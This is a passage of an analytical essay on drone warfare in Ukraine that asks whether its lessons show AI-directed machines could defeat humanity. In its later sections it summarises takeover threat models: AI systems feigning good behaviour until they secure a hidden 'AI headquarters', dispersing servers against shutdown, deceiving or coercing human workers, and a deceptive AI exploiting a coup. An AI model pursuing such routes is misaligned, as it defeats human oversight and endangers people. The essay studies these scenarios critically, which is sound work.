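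The same report offers an explanation that doesn't depend on which weapons caused the losses. Russia was recruiting 30,000 to 35,000 soldiers a month, but over 25,000 a month were being killed or seriously wounded. Nearly all its recruits were replacing losses, so it couldn't build up a force for a larger attack.

### How twos and fives get through

Russian infantry got across by making themselves harder for drones to detect. According to Watling, soldiers moved in groups of two to five under sheets that hid their body heat. A command post watched them by drone and guided them by radio to a hiding place near the Ukrainian positions, where they might live for days on the supplies they carried.

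Even before they attacked, they tested how strongly Ukraine held the area and threatened the supply of its forward positions. They also drew Ukrainian reconnaissance drones into searching the ground close to the line, which exposed the drones' crews to Russian strikes. When the weather turned bad, larger groups raced forward on motorcycles, buggies and sometimes armoured vehicles, and dug in. From the new positions, Russia could bring its drones and guns within range of the supply routes of neighbouring Ukrainian units, which then had to withdraw.

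The method worked partly because Ukraine had too few infantry to search the gaps between its positions. Watling attributes this shortage to recruitment shortfalls and argues that drones had been compensating for them.

Infiltration also needs a constant supply of men. If λ soldiers set out each day, a share p of them arrive, and each survivor lasts T days before he dies, withdraws or surrenders, the number in place settles at

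N = λ × p × T.

If half the men a commander sends arrive and each lasts five days, he has to send 12 a day to keep 30 in place. If the defenders halve both the share who arrive and the time each lasts, he has to send 48 a day. Small improvements in detection and clearance can therefore make infiltration unsustainable quite suddenly.

Russian infiltration seems to have become less effective in 2026. Kostiantyn Mashovets, a retired Ukrainian colonel, said this was because Ukrainian forces were better at finding and killing infiltrators and because Russian forces had dwindled. Russia now advanced only where it could keep up a practically continuous flow of troops, he said in *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. Russian attacks around Dobropillia, the main target, fell from at least 30 a day in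 October to about 17 in November.

### Who gets the credit for 2026

Some writers credit machines for the change. Defense One, an American military news site, wrote in June 2026 that several trends had turned in Ukraine's favour, mainly because of its focus on AI and robotics. The article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Thanks To Robots, Ukraine Is Now Talking About Winning, Not Just Surviving*, said that Ukrainian drones and ground robots could hold territory and even retake it. Davyd Aloian, an official at Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, told the site that combined attacks by air and ground systems had begun as experiments more than a year earlier and that the army was now introducing them on a massive scale. In July the site's technology editor went further in a video whose title, *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, presents the outcome as settled (Tucker, 2026).

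Five months later Russia still held about 19 per cent of Ukraine. The claim about ground robots is also weak. The great majority of their missions were supply and evacuation, and soldiers took over the ground in the documented assaults. Aloian was also describing his own government's programme. The case for aerial drones is much stronger, because they attacked the roads, pilots and infiltrators that Russia's advance depended on.

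The timing of the slowdown gives some support to Rob Lee's emphasis on the Starlink cutoff of 1 February. DeepState's weekly count of Russian gains fell from 90 square kilometres at the end of January to 53, 28 and then 21 by 22 February, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow’s territorial gains falter as world marks fourth anniversary of Russia’s invasion* (2026). But Russia's pace had also more than halved between other periods without any such event, and its October 2025 slump came just before its fastest month. A three-week fall in winter would be weak evidence by itself. Russia's failure to regain its pace over the following nine months is stronger evidence of a lasting change, though by then Ukraine's mid-range strikes had also begun.

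The clearest way killing could have affected the front line is by leaving Russia short of soldiers. Ukraine's General Staff put Russian losses at 54,400 in October and 68,104 in November, both records when it published them. If Russia still recruited at most 35,000 soldiers a month, as Latvian intelligence estimated for 2025, losses exceeded recruitment by over 19,000 in October and 33,000 in November, minus any wounded soldiers who returned to duty. ISW also judged that Russia was recruiting fewer soldiers than it lost. If drones caused most of these losses, they were reducing the number of soldiers Russia had for infiltration.

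These are Ukraine's estimates of enemy losses, however, and November's is odd because it rose by a quarter while attacks in the main sector fell by almost half. More armoured assaults and longer-range strikes could explain the mismatch, and so could overcounting. ISW's figure of 3,424 casualties per square kilometre in November follows from its inputs but is not very informative, because the net gain was close to zero. Dividing by the ground that Russia consolidated gives about 350 casualties per square kilometre, still over four times the rate for 2025.

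Forecasts based on this kind of data also become inaccurate quickly. Early in 2026, Midttun projected that Russian casualties would fall to about 360,000 for the year. Casualties in October and November alone reached a third of that total.

### Continuity or a break

Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli and colleagues examined the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (International Security, 2022), published before drones dominated the war in Ukraine. They argued that air warfare remained a contest between hiding and finding. Drones did well against opponents who lacked radars, air defences and electronic warfare, and badly against those who had them.

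The 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war was hard to reconcile with this view. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy large numbers of Armenian tanks and air-defence systems, and it won in 44 days. But many of those air defences were old, and Azerbaijani infantry still had to fight their way into Shusha to finish the war. Similarly, early in the Russia–Ukraine war, Ukraine's large Turkish drones did well against disorganised Russian columns but became much less useful once Russia had set up its air defences.

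The argument applies less well to small FPV drones. The article's cases mostly involved larger aircraft, and a missile that costs far more than its target is a poor defence against thousands of 400-dollar drones. Hiding and finding still matter, though. Russian infiltrators hide under heat-masking sheets and Ukrainian pilots in cellars.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Back in the Trenches* (Foreign Affairs, summer 2023) that losses in Ukraine were heavy but not unusual for a major war. He compared them with tank losses in the two world wars. Over four days at Amiens in August 1918, Britain lost the use of nearly all its tanks. Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of the year, and Britain lost about a third of its armour in Normandy in three days of Operation Goodwood in July 1944. Armies kept using tanks after these losses.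 Biddle argued that the outcome of a battle depended more on how well armies used cover, dispersed and coordinated their weapons than on any new device.

Biddle was writing before drones caused most casualties, and his measure, the loss rate, also falls when commanders keep tanks away from the front. Ukraine's General Staff claimed 9,655 Russian tank losses in the first three years, or over 3,200 a year, and 1,813 in 2025. The drop may reflect fewer tanks at the front rather than a safer battlefield, since Ukrainian reconnaissance saw only 23 Russian tanks near the entire front in most of August 2025. The claimed losses for 2025 average 150 a month, which is hard to reconcile with 23 sightings unless August was exceptionally quiet or the claims included damaged tanks that returned to service.

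Biddle's broader point has held up better. Armour returned in Operation Vivaldi after a long preparation by drones, as one would expect if skill and coordination still decided attacks.

Justin Bronk of RUSI, speaking to Forces News in 2025, agreed that drones hadn't replaced older weapons but said they were "increasingly required to get your high-end weapon systems through to target". He also warned Western armies that relying on drones would suit Moscow, since Russia had the best counter-drone defences in the world. In 2026, he credited Ukraine's deep strikes with giving its mid-range drones room to operate. This later account gives drones a larger role, because they mainly open the way for other drones.

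Those who see the war as a break with earlier wars point to how armies now fight. Midttun calls drones the war's centre of gravity and thinks tanks are increasingly irrelevant. The Latvian service says that unmanned systems largely determine whether attacks and defences succeed. Watling stands between the two camps. He calls constant observation of the battlefield the most transformative element of the war, but expects infantry, armour and artillery to remain necessary in new combinations.

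Much of the disagreement arises because each side of the debate measures different things. Advance rates and losses resemble those in other wars of position, but the disappearance of tank columns and the seven-kilometre walk to a medical post are unfamiliar. The evidence that drones changed the battlefield is stronger than the evidence that they were decisive. The front was nearly static in 2023, when FPV drones had only just arrived. It moved faster as the drones spread, then nearly stopped again in 2026. A single cause would not easily explain that sequence.

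### What the war can't separate

Drones also spread because both armies were short of other resources. Watling writes that after Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed, its units had to hold a long front without enough recruits, and that political disputes in Washington interrupted American supplies. Ukraine could build drones itself, so it expanded their use. Midttun estimates that by early 2026 drones provided about 60 per cent of Ukraine's firepower at the front and artillery 40 per cent.

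Russia was also short of shells and armoured vehicles. Its artillery fired 40,000 to 60,000 shells a day in the autumn of 2022 and 23,000 by the spring of 2025. It was losing about 2,400 armoured infantry vehicles a year and building 900, and its Soviet-era stores were almost empty. Russia sent infantry forward on foot and on motorcycles partly because of drones and partly because it had fewer vehicles.

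Neither side controlled the air. Midttun writes that Russian combat aircraft have not operated over Ukrainian-held territory since the spring of 2022. An air force that could fly there would attack drone crews, workshops and jammers throughout the kill zone, and nobody knows how effective drones would be under those attacks. An army with plenty of shells, infantry and aircraft might use just as many drones, but would use them differently.

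Russia's advance in 2025 is a partial test of whether a shortage of explosives caused the deadlock, because Russia had more men and firepower than Ukraine. It dropped about 48,500 glide bombs that year, or ten for each square kilometre it gained in Ukraine. If it fired shells all year at the spring rate, it also used some 1,700 of them per square kilometre. It still advanced slowly, so a shortage of explosives can't be the whole reason for the deadlock. According to Watling, another reason is that Russia barely trained its infantry and failed to exploit the openings its drones and bombs had made. A well-trained army with the same weapons might have done better.

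### Exercise Hedgehog

Exercises can test match-ups that have not occurred in the war, such as well-equipped NATO troops against Ukrainian pilots. Hedgehog 2025, held in Estonia that May, involved more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries, along with Ukrainian drone specialists, some of them straight from the front. The Wall Street Journal described the results in February 2026. In one scenario, a battle group of several thousand, including British and Estonian troops, tried to attack. A team of about ten Ukrainians on the opposing side mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles in roughly half a day and made some 30 other strikes. Aivar Hanniotti of the Estonian Defence League, a volunteer force, said that the opposing side as a whole had put two battalions out of action in a day.

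By his account, the attackers moved without disguise and left tents and vehicles in the open. The organisers also intended to put units under stress. The exercise was meant to test whether these NATO troops were prepared for drones, and the result is good evidence that they were not in 2025.

The exercise is much weaker evidence about how many soldiers ten pilots can defeat. Ten people made 47 strikes in half a day, or about a tenth of a person-day per strike. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces needed about 11 person-days per hit in autumn 2026, roughly a hundred times as much. Part of the gap arises because the exercise figure leaves out mechanics, trainers and headquarters staff. The rest arises because the exercise's targets were easier to find and its pilots weren't being killed.

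An exercise's scoring can also count one strike as a destroyed vehicle, although the modified armour that Watling studied survived 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. At the illustrative rate of 3.7 drones per hit, 47 real hits would have taken about 174 drones, and five two-person crews flying fifteen-minute sorties would have needed nearly nine hours without a break.

The troops in Estonia also had no time to adapt. Russian and Ukrainian units that lost vehicles this way in 2023 had added cages, nets, jammers and shotguns by 2025, and had stopped parking in the open.

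## From this war to a war between humans and AI-directed machines

In *All non-drone militaries are obsolete* (Noahpinion, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith took Hedgehog as evidence that NATO's armies are out of date. He argued that drones are cheap enough to overwhelm any more expensive weapon, so any army not built around them is obsolete. He was thinking of wars between states, especially one in which China builds far more drones than the democracies can. Other writers have asked whether machines run by AI could defeat people in general. If they could, people who had let AI systems control large numbers of weapons couldn't count on force to undo a mistake.

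### Which authors argue from Ukraine

Holden Karnofsky's blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. Karnofsky sets aside why they might turn on people. He assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its owner could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money and rent more computers until they rivalled humanity in numbers and resources.

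*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a person could use AI to seize power. A coup today needs willing soldiers. Robots that fully replaced soldiers could obey one leader because the army's command structure allowed it, because their developer had secretly built that loyalty into the software, or because someone had hacked them. The whole army would not have to be automated, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other units from intervening. Someone with sole access to the best AI might also build a new force in secret. The paper adds that a deceptive AI could help with a coup and later seize power for itself.

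Neither work builds its case on the war in Ukraine, but Harry Law does in *Ukraine Just Demonstrated What AGI War Could Look Like*, a TIME essay of June 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can learn and apply knowledge across most fields. Law argued that AGI could have done much of the work behind Operation Spiderweb, such as planning the lorry routes, setting up front companies, forging documents and guiding the drones as one swarm. He concluded that "the hardware for an AGI warfighter is ready" and only the software is missing. He mostly described AGI as a tool for human attackers.

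John Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, starts from the Khartiia brigade's robot assault near Lyptsi. Rulers have always had to worry that soldiers might desert or mutiny, and robots do neither. Severini expects power to move from citizens to the firms that make the machines, but thinks politics will remain a human activity. He writes that the machines at Lyptsi set up a defensive perimeter but doesn't mention that infantry then took over the ground.

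Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that drones in Ukraine mostly need one pilot each and don't cooperate. He thought cooperation would matter more than better drones, because no commander can direct 10,000 soldiers individually, but software might be able to direct 10,000 drones. He expected war at that scale and speed to be decades away. When the interviewer asked whether an AI could seize power, he asked how exactly it would do so, and said that armed forces would probably have to be much more automated first.

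Writers who reason from the war therefore mostly draw conclusions about rival states, surprise attacks, or governments and their citizens. Those who argue that AI could overpower a whole society reason from what future AI might be able to do. An argument from the war in Ukraine to a human defeat by AI has to combine both kinds of reasoning.

### The inference in four premises

The combined argument needs roughly these premises:

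1. Unmanned weapons can dominate a battlefield.
2. AI and robots can replace the people who now work behind those weapons.
3. A force without those people would fight at least as well as one with them.
4. Humans could not answer with the same cheap weapons, with jamming or with sabotage.

The conclusion needs all four. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it were true, would give the conclusion

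0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

A low number here would not mean people were safe from AI. Karnofsky also considers engineered diseases and the takeover of other people's computers, and the war provides no evidence about the first and little about the second. The argument leaves open whether AI systems would ever want to fight.

### Can unmanned weapons dominate a battlefield?

An army can dominate a battlefield by stopping the enemy from moving or by taking his ground. Drones have stopped movement by causing most casualties and making roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary trucks. There is much less evidence that they can take ground. Thomas Harding (2026) reported in *Rise of the machines* that ground robots and aerial drones had helped Ukraine to retake up to 600 square kilometres, but infantry took part in these advances, and the figure doesn't separate their contribution from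 the machines'. Even Smith accepts that an army can't yet hold territory without people.

Some of Smith's numbers also overstate the role of drones. He writes that drones cause 96 per cent of Russian casualties, but that is their share of the casualties recorded on video. His figure of about 60,000 FPV drones a day equals 22 million a year, more than twice the number of drones of all types that President Zelensky said Ukraine was building. Ukrainian unmanned units reported about 12,000 combat missions a day in April 2026.

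Older weapons also made drones in Ukraine more effective. RUSI points out that minefields slowed the Russians and that artillery, guided rockets, cruise missiles and glide bombs forced them to disperse. It expects that Russia would cope with drones much more easily if Ukraine lacked those weapons. This weakens the case for an all-drone army but not for an AI-directed force, which could also have mines and artillery if it controlled the factories and depots.

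A bigger problem is that both armies have drones. Drones' share of casualties therefore shows how many of the losses they cause, but not how an army with drones would do against one without. The evidence on that comes from Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020 and from the Hedgehog exercise in Estonia, and in both the losing side was badly prepared. If humans had their own drone forces in a war against machines, the best comparison would be the deadlock of 2023 to 2026. A sudden attack on people without drones would look more like Hedgehog.

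### Can AI and robots replace the people behind them?

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces need roughly 11 days of one person's service for each target they hit. Scharre's hope for autonomy is that one person could launch a swarm of 100 drones, where today 100 drones need 100 pilots. That would save only part of the work. Let f be the share of the labour that goes into flying, and k the number of drones one person can control. The labour that remains, as a share of today's, is

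1 − f + f / k.

If flying takes half of the branch's labour and one person controls 100 drones, 50.5 per cent of the labour remains, and each hit still takes about 5.6 days of work. Even if one person could control a million drones, the figure would not fall below 5.5, because the other half of the work includes repairs, transport, arming the drones and checking the results. Nobody has published the share of labour spent on flying, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why swarms alone would not remove the need for people.

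Ground robots have so far moved soldiers away from the fighting more than they have replaced them. RAND notes that people steer most of these robots remotely, so the robots don't drastically reduce the personnel an army needs. The Lowy Institute describes a new Ukrainian robot that carries FPV drones to a hidden launch point and releases them. It still needs operators, but they can stay farther back. Robots on wheels and tracks also can't climb, jump or wade as infantry can, which limits where they could replace soldiers.

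Law concedes much of this. He thinks work such as soldering detonators, balancing rotors and packing warheads would be hard to automate without a dedicated factory line, which people would have to set up. He adds that explosives and batteries deteriorate in storage, so even a hidden stock of drones would need caretakers, and that someone would have to install antennas and relays. These concessions are hard to reconcile with his claim that the hardware is ready.

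Smith cites a more optimistic source, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of the drone software company The Fourth Law. Azhnyuk, who sells such software, told him that a soldier can now point to an area on a smartphone and have a drone fly there, find the enemy, bomb him and come back. Other evidence suggests that drones that choose their own targets are still in combat trials. Even if the system works as Azhnyuk says, the soldier still has to bring the drone to the front, charge it and load the next bomb.

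Forethought's argument relies on future robots for the physical work. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about 18 dollars an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below 1 dollar. If assembling an FPV drone takes four hours, robot labour would add 72 dollars to its cost at 18 dollars an hour and 4 dollars at 1 dollar an hour. Both amounts are small compared with the drone's price of 300 to 400 dollars. The main question is therefore whether robots can do the work at all, and Forethought acknowledges that matching people at every task would take significant technical progress.

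Ukraine is a good test of how close machines are to arming and repairing drones without people, because it is short of soldiers and rewards units for using robots. If Ukrainians still do these jobs by hand, it is probably because nobody has a machine that does them well enough under those conditions. But the test covers only the technology of the past few years, in workshops that mostly lack the money for large automated plants.

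An AI-directed force might also not need to replace everyone. Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit people by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Spiderweb was a small example of deception, since the lorry drivers apparently did not know they were carrying weapons. But deceiving tens of thousands of workers through months of open war would be much harder than deceiving a few drivers once. After the first battles, anyone building motors or drones would have good reason to ask who was buying them. Some might carry on out of fear or for money, as people have done under many military occupations.

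The number of people a force needs also affects who can stop it. Scharre cites dictators who fell because their troops refused to fire on protesters. He agrees with Forethought that automation weakens this check but is unsure by how much, since a dictator already needs only a minority on his side. Partial automation would also help a plotter, because a small loyal staff is easier to find than a large one. The replacement premise can therefore be false for an AI fighting alone but still partly true for a human dictator.

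### Would a force without people fight as well?

Machines would have one large advantage because they would not need to save their own. The chief of staff of a Ukrainian drone regiment told RUSI that the Russians had the easier task "because they set out to kill while we must kill and save our people". Much of the work of Ukraine's ground robots is bringing soldiers food and water and carrying out the wounded. Crews lost six robots to rescue one man, whereas an AI-directed force would have left a damaged machine where it was. The force would still need ammunition, batteries and spare parts, so its supply lines would shrink but not disappear.

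An AI-directed army would also replace its losses from factories. Russia recruited up to 35,000 soldiers a month in 2025, mostly to replace the dead and wounded. Buying 35,000 ground robots a month at $15,000 to $20,000 each would cost $525 million to $700 million a month. A large state could afford that, but these are supply robots and can't fight their way through a cellar as infantry can. Robots that could would cost more, and nobody knows how much.

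Russia is already a partial test of an army that doesn't protect its soldiers. RUSI's Jack Watling found that its disregard for their lives also had military drawbacks. Russia relied increasingly on undertrained infantry to advance, and too few survived long enough to gain experience. Machines would avoid this loss of experience. Scharre points out that pilots are scarce and take time to train, while copying software costs almost nothing, so a lesson from one lost drone could reach every other drone the same day.

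Drones running identical software also make identical mistakes, whereas a decoy that fools one human pilot may not fool the next. Researchers at Forethought warn that if one AI project designed most of a country's weapons in a hurry, it would probably reuse the same techniques, so a few flaws could compromise most of the force. They were describing a danger to the state that owned the weapons, but an AI-directed force would have the same weakness if its enemies found the flaws first.

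Scharre's main worry is that autonomous systems fail badly in situations they weren't trained for. Armies in Ukraine can test a weapon against the enemy they are fighting and correct it within weeks. A force that starts a new war can only guess what the enemy will do. Scharre thinks software could learn to tell a rifle from a rake, but it is much harder to tell whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding against thieves.

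The pilots Watling spoke to in 2025 also preferred manual control. A weapons officer said they would never use automatic lock-on while they had the video feed, because it made them far less effective against most targets. Lock-on did help against air defences, other drones and jamming antennas, which have regular outlines. Guidance software has improved since then, though the strongest claims for it come from its makers.

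This evidence concerns small programs on cheap chips, while Karnofsky assumes AI as capable as a person. A capable AI running in a data centre would have to reach its weapons by radio, satellite or cable. Watling reports that crews can drive ground robots from far behind the front despite a two-second delay in the video. In two seconds, a robot at 15 kilometres an hour moves about 8 metres, but an FPV drone at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 metres, and Watling says its pilot would probably crash. A distant AI could therefore steer a slow robot or choose a drone's target, but the drone would have to fly itself or take orders from a nearby computer, which would be a target, as drone crews are now.

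Speed might make up for some of these weaknesses. In a report for the Hudson Institute, Can Kasapoglu argues that the war is already fought at machine speed and that drones let small formations achieve results out of proportion to their size. Watling noticed that Ukrainian operators could see far more targets than they could hit. Software that assigned drones faster would help them hit more, though they would also need more drones. Scharre expects physical limits to remain because missiles and aircraft still need time to reach their targets, and he thinks even a lightning ground invasion would take days at minimum.

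The will to fight also matters less when one side's forces don't have any. Scharre was among the analysts who expected Russia to win quickly in 2022, and he thinks Ukraine's morale and leadership explain much of why it didn't. He mentions an argument by Kenneth Payne, a scholar of war and AI, that defenders usually care more about the outcome, so fighting by machines would take away one of their advantages. Scharre isn't sure the argument is valid. Humans fighting an AI-directed force would still have their own will to fight, but they couldn't win by making the enemy tired of losses, so they would have to destroy its ability to fight.

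### Could humans answer in kind?

Cheap weapons have mostly helped the weaker side so far. They helped Ukraine drive back the Black Sea Fleet, and Scharre expects drones to benefit less capable armed forces more than strong ones. People fighting an AI-directed force could build FPV drones in small workshops, as hundreds of Ukrainian companies do, but production would soon stop without imported motors, batteries and chips. Azhnyuk told Smith that China could build 4 billion FPV drones a year, compared with the 4 million that Ukraine built in 2025. Azhnyuk has products to sell, but even a tenth of his estimate would be a large advantage. Much therefore depends on who controls the factories when the fighting starts.

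Jamming would help less than it did in 2023. The Institute for the Study of War urged Ukraine in 2025 to buy weapons that physically destroy drones because Russian models had become harder to jam. But jamming could still make an AI-directed force choose between keeping its radio links, which would reveal the positions of its transmitters, and giving them up, which would end coordination among its weapons.

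Human forces could also lose their communication links, as Russian units did when SpaceX cut off their Starlink terminals. Severini describes a dispute between SpaceX and the Pentagon over the subscription for controlling American drones during the war with Iran, which ended with each drone costing twice as much. An AI that controlled such a network could ground enemy drones that relied on it or make them very expensive to use. It might also hack them, according to the Forethought paper. Fibre-optic drones, mines and artillery would be harder to switch off remotely, which gives armies a reason to keep them.

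The authors disagree most about sabotage. Ben Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, dismisses the idea of cutting off a rogue AI's power and resources as hoping that old strategies will still work. Karnofsky takes it more seriously. He accepts that if people realised what was happening, they could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers stood. He therefore expects AI systems to behave well until they have acquired what he calls an "AI headquarters", a protected site with its own servers and factories. They might hide it behind human owners, move it underground, divide it among many places or build up enough weapons to deter an attack.

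Karnofsky's reply depends heavily on secrecy and preparation, and the war offers some evidence on both. Ukraine hid 117 drones inside Russia for Operation Spiderweb, and Russia didn't find them. But an army with factories is much larger than a hidden stock of drones, and both sides' arms plants have been hard to hide once the other side looked for them.

### Attacking servers and attacking people

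The kill zone inflicts heavy losses on any side that advances, so a war between humans and AI-directed machines would depend partly on which side had to attack. If humans had to capture a guarded site run by AI, they would cross the same kind of ground as an army in Ukraine, against machines that don't need sleep and have no crews to kill. In that case, the war in Ukraine suggests that the machines would have the advantage.

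Humans might be able to strike the site from a distance instead of capturing it, because a data centre or a power station can't move. Ukrainian drones have reached refineries and air bases deep inside Russia. In May 2026 they hit a refinery and an oil depot near Moscow, one of the best-defended areas in the country, according to the Kyiv Independent. Even at 1.2 million dollars for each drone that arrives, the top of the range for well-defended targets, such strikes cost little compared with the value of a large computing site. However, a small warhead may do little damage to a hardened building.

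Russia's refineries also show how repairs undo the damage. If strikes close h sites a week and each takes w weeks to repair, the average number out of action is

h × w.

If a site takes three weeks to repair, keeping half of 10 sites closed requires fewer than two successful strikes a week, while keeping half of 350 closed requires 58. Dividing an AI's servers among many sites would therefore protect it against raids, as Karnofsky suggests, but each site would need power, connections and guards, and people would have more chances to notice one.

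Guarding a site against a swarm launched nearby would be hard for either side. Azhnyuk described to Smith an anti-drone laser that costs around $3 million and needs about three seconds to stop each FPV drone, at a range of up to 2 kilometres. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in two minutes, so the laser could stop at most 40 in one wave. If 100 drones attacked at once, costing $500 each or $50,000 in total, at least 60 would get past the laser. Nets, guns and interceptors would stop some of those.

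Machines attacking people would face different problems, because people move around and far outnumber trenches. Ukrainian drones keep watch over a belt about 20 kilometres deep on the Russian side of a 1,200-kilometre front. That belt covers 24,000 square kilometres, or about 4 per cent of the area of Ukraine. At the rate of 12,000 missions a day, covering the whole country just as densely would take about 300,000 missions a day, or 110 million a year. The real number could be much lower, because most people are concentrated in towns, or higher, because towns have many more places to hide. No force of that size exists today, but it would be well within the output that Azhnyuk claims for China.

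Holding a population also takes more than watching it. An occupier who wants a working society has to find the resisters without killing everyone else, and people have to keep growing food and running the water supply. In Forethought's most extreme scenario, thousands of small drones patrol a capital and suppress opposition after a coup. That may be possible in one city when most of the country accepts the new ruler. Russia has used hundreds of thousands of soldiers and bombed Ukraine for four years, but it has not made Ukrainians accept its rule beyond the land its troops hold.

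An AI that didn't need people wouldn't have this difficulty, since it wouldn't care whom it hit. Karnofsky counts killing, enslaving or containing people each as a defeat for humanity. To kill people, an AI-directed force could leave them in the countryside and destroy power, transport and food supplies. Russia's campaign against the electricity grid, with thousands of drones a month, has caused great hardship without making Ukraine collapse. But Ukraine has air defences, repair crews and allies who send equipment and money, whereas humans fighting a war everywhere at once would have no allies outside it.

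Some differences between the war in Ukraine and a war against AI-directed machines would favor the humans, and others would favor the machines. The machines would depend on fixed sites and long supply chains, which would make them easier to hurt than infantry in cellars. But because they would be indifferent to losses, and possibly to civilian deaths, they could use tactics that neither army in Ukraine could keep up for long.

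### What would change the assessment

The table lists developments that analysts could look for in this war or in later ones and in exercises.

| Premise | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned weapons can dominate a battlefield | An army with drones but little infantry takes ground from an enemy who also has drones, and keeps it for months | Interceptors or aircraft make roads near the front safe for trucks again |
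| AI and robots can replace the people behind them | Robots routinely arm and repair drones, and labour per hit falls tenfold | Drone forces keep adding people as fast as they add hits, although self-guiding drones have become common |
| A force without people would fight as well | Pilots choose automatic targeting even when the video link works, and published launch counts show more hits | Decoys and new tactics defeat autonomous weapons faster than developers can retrain them |
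| Humans could not answer in kind | Cheap defences protect large fixed sites from mass raids for a year, or one supplier disarms an army by cutting it off | Raids keep such sites closed despite repairs, or small workshops make good drones without imported parts |

Some events will attract more attention than they deserve. The Telegraph's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line ‘cavalry’* (2026) quotes Robert Tollast of RUSI, who expects the first fight between robots soon. If people steer the robots on both sides, we will learn about remote control from that fight and very little about AI. Another announcement that machines have captured a position would matter only if soldiers didn't move in afterwards.

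Exercises could fill one gap in the evidence from the war. NATO could repeat the Hedgehog exercise with troops who had months to prepare and drones of their own, then run it again with software in place of the Ukrainian pilots and the same weapons and terrain. Comparing the two runs would test whether removing the pilots made the force better or worse. It would not test repair or production, which an exercise of a few days can't reproduce.

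Labour per hit would be the most useful number to follow over time, because it would show whether software was replacing people or just letting the same people launch more attacks. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces already publish their missions and hits, so they would only have to add how many people they employ.
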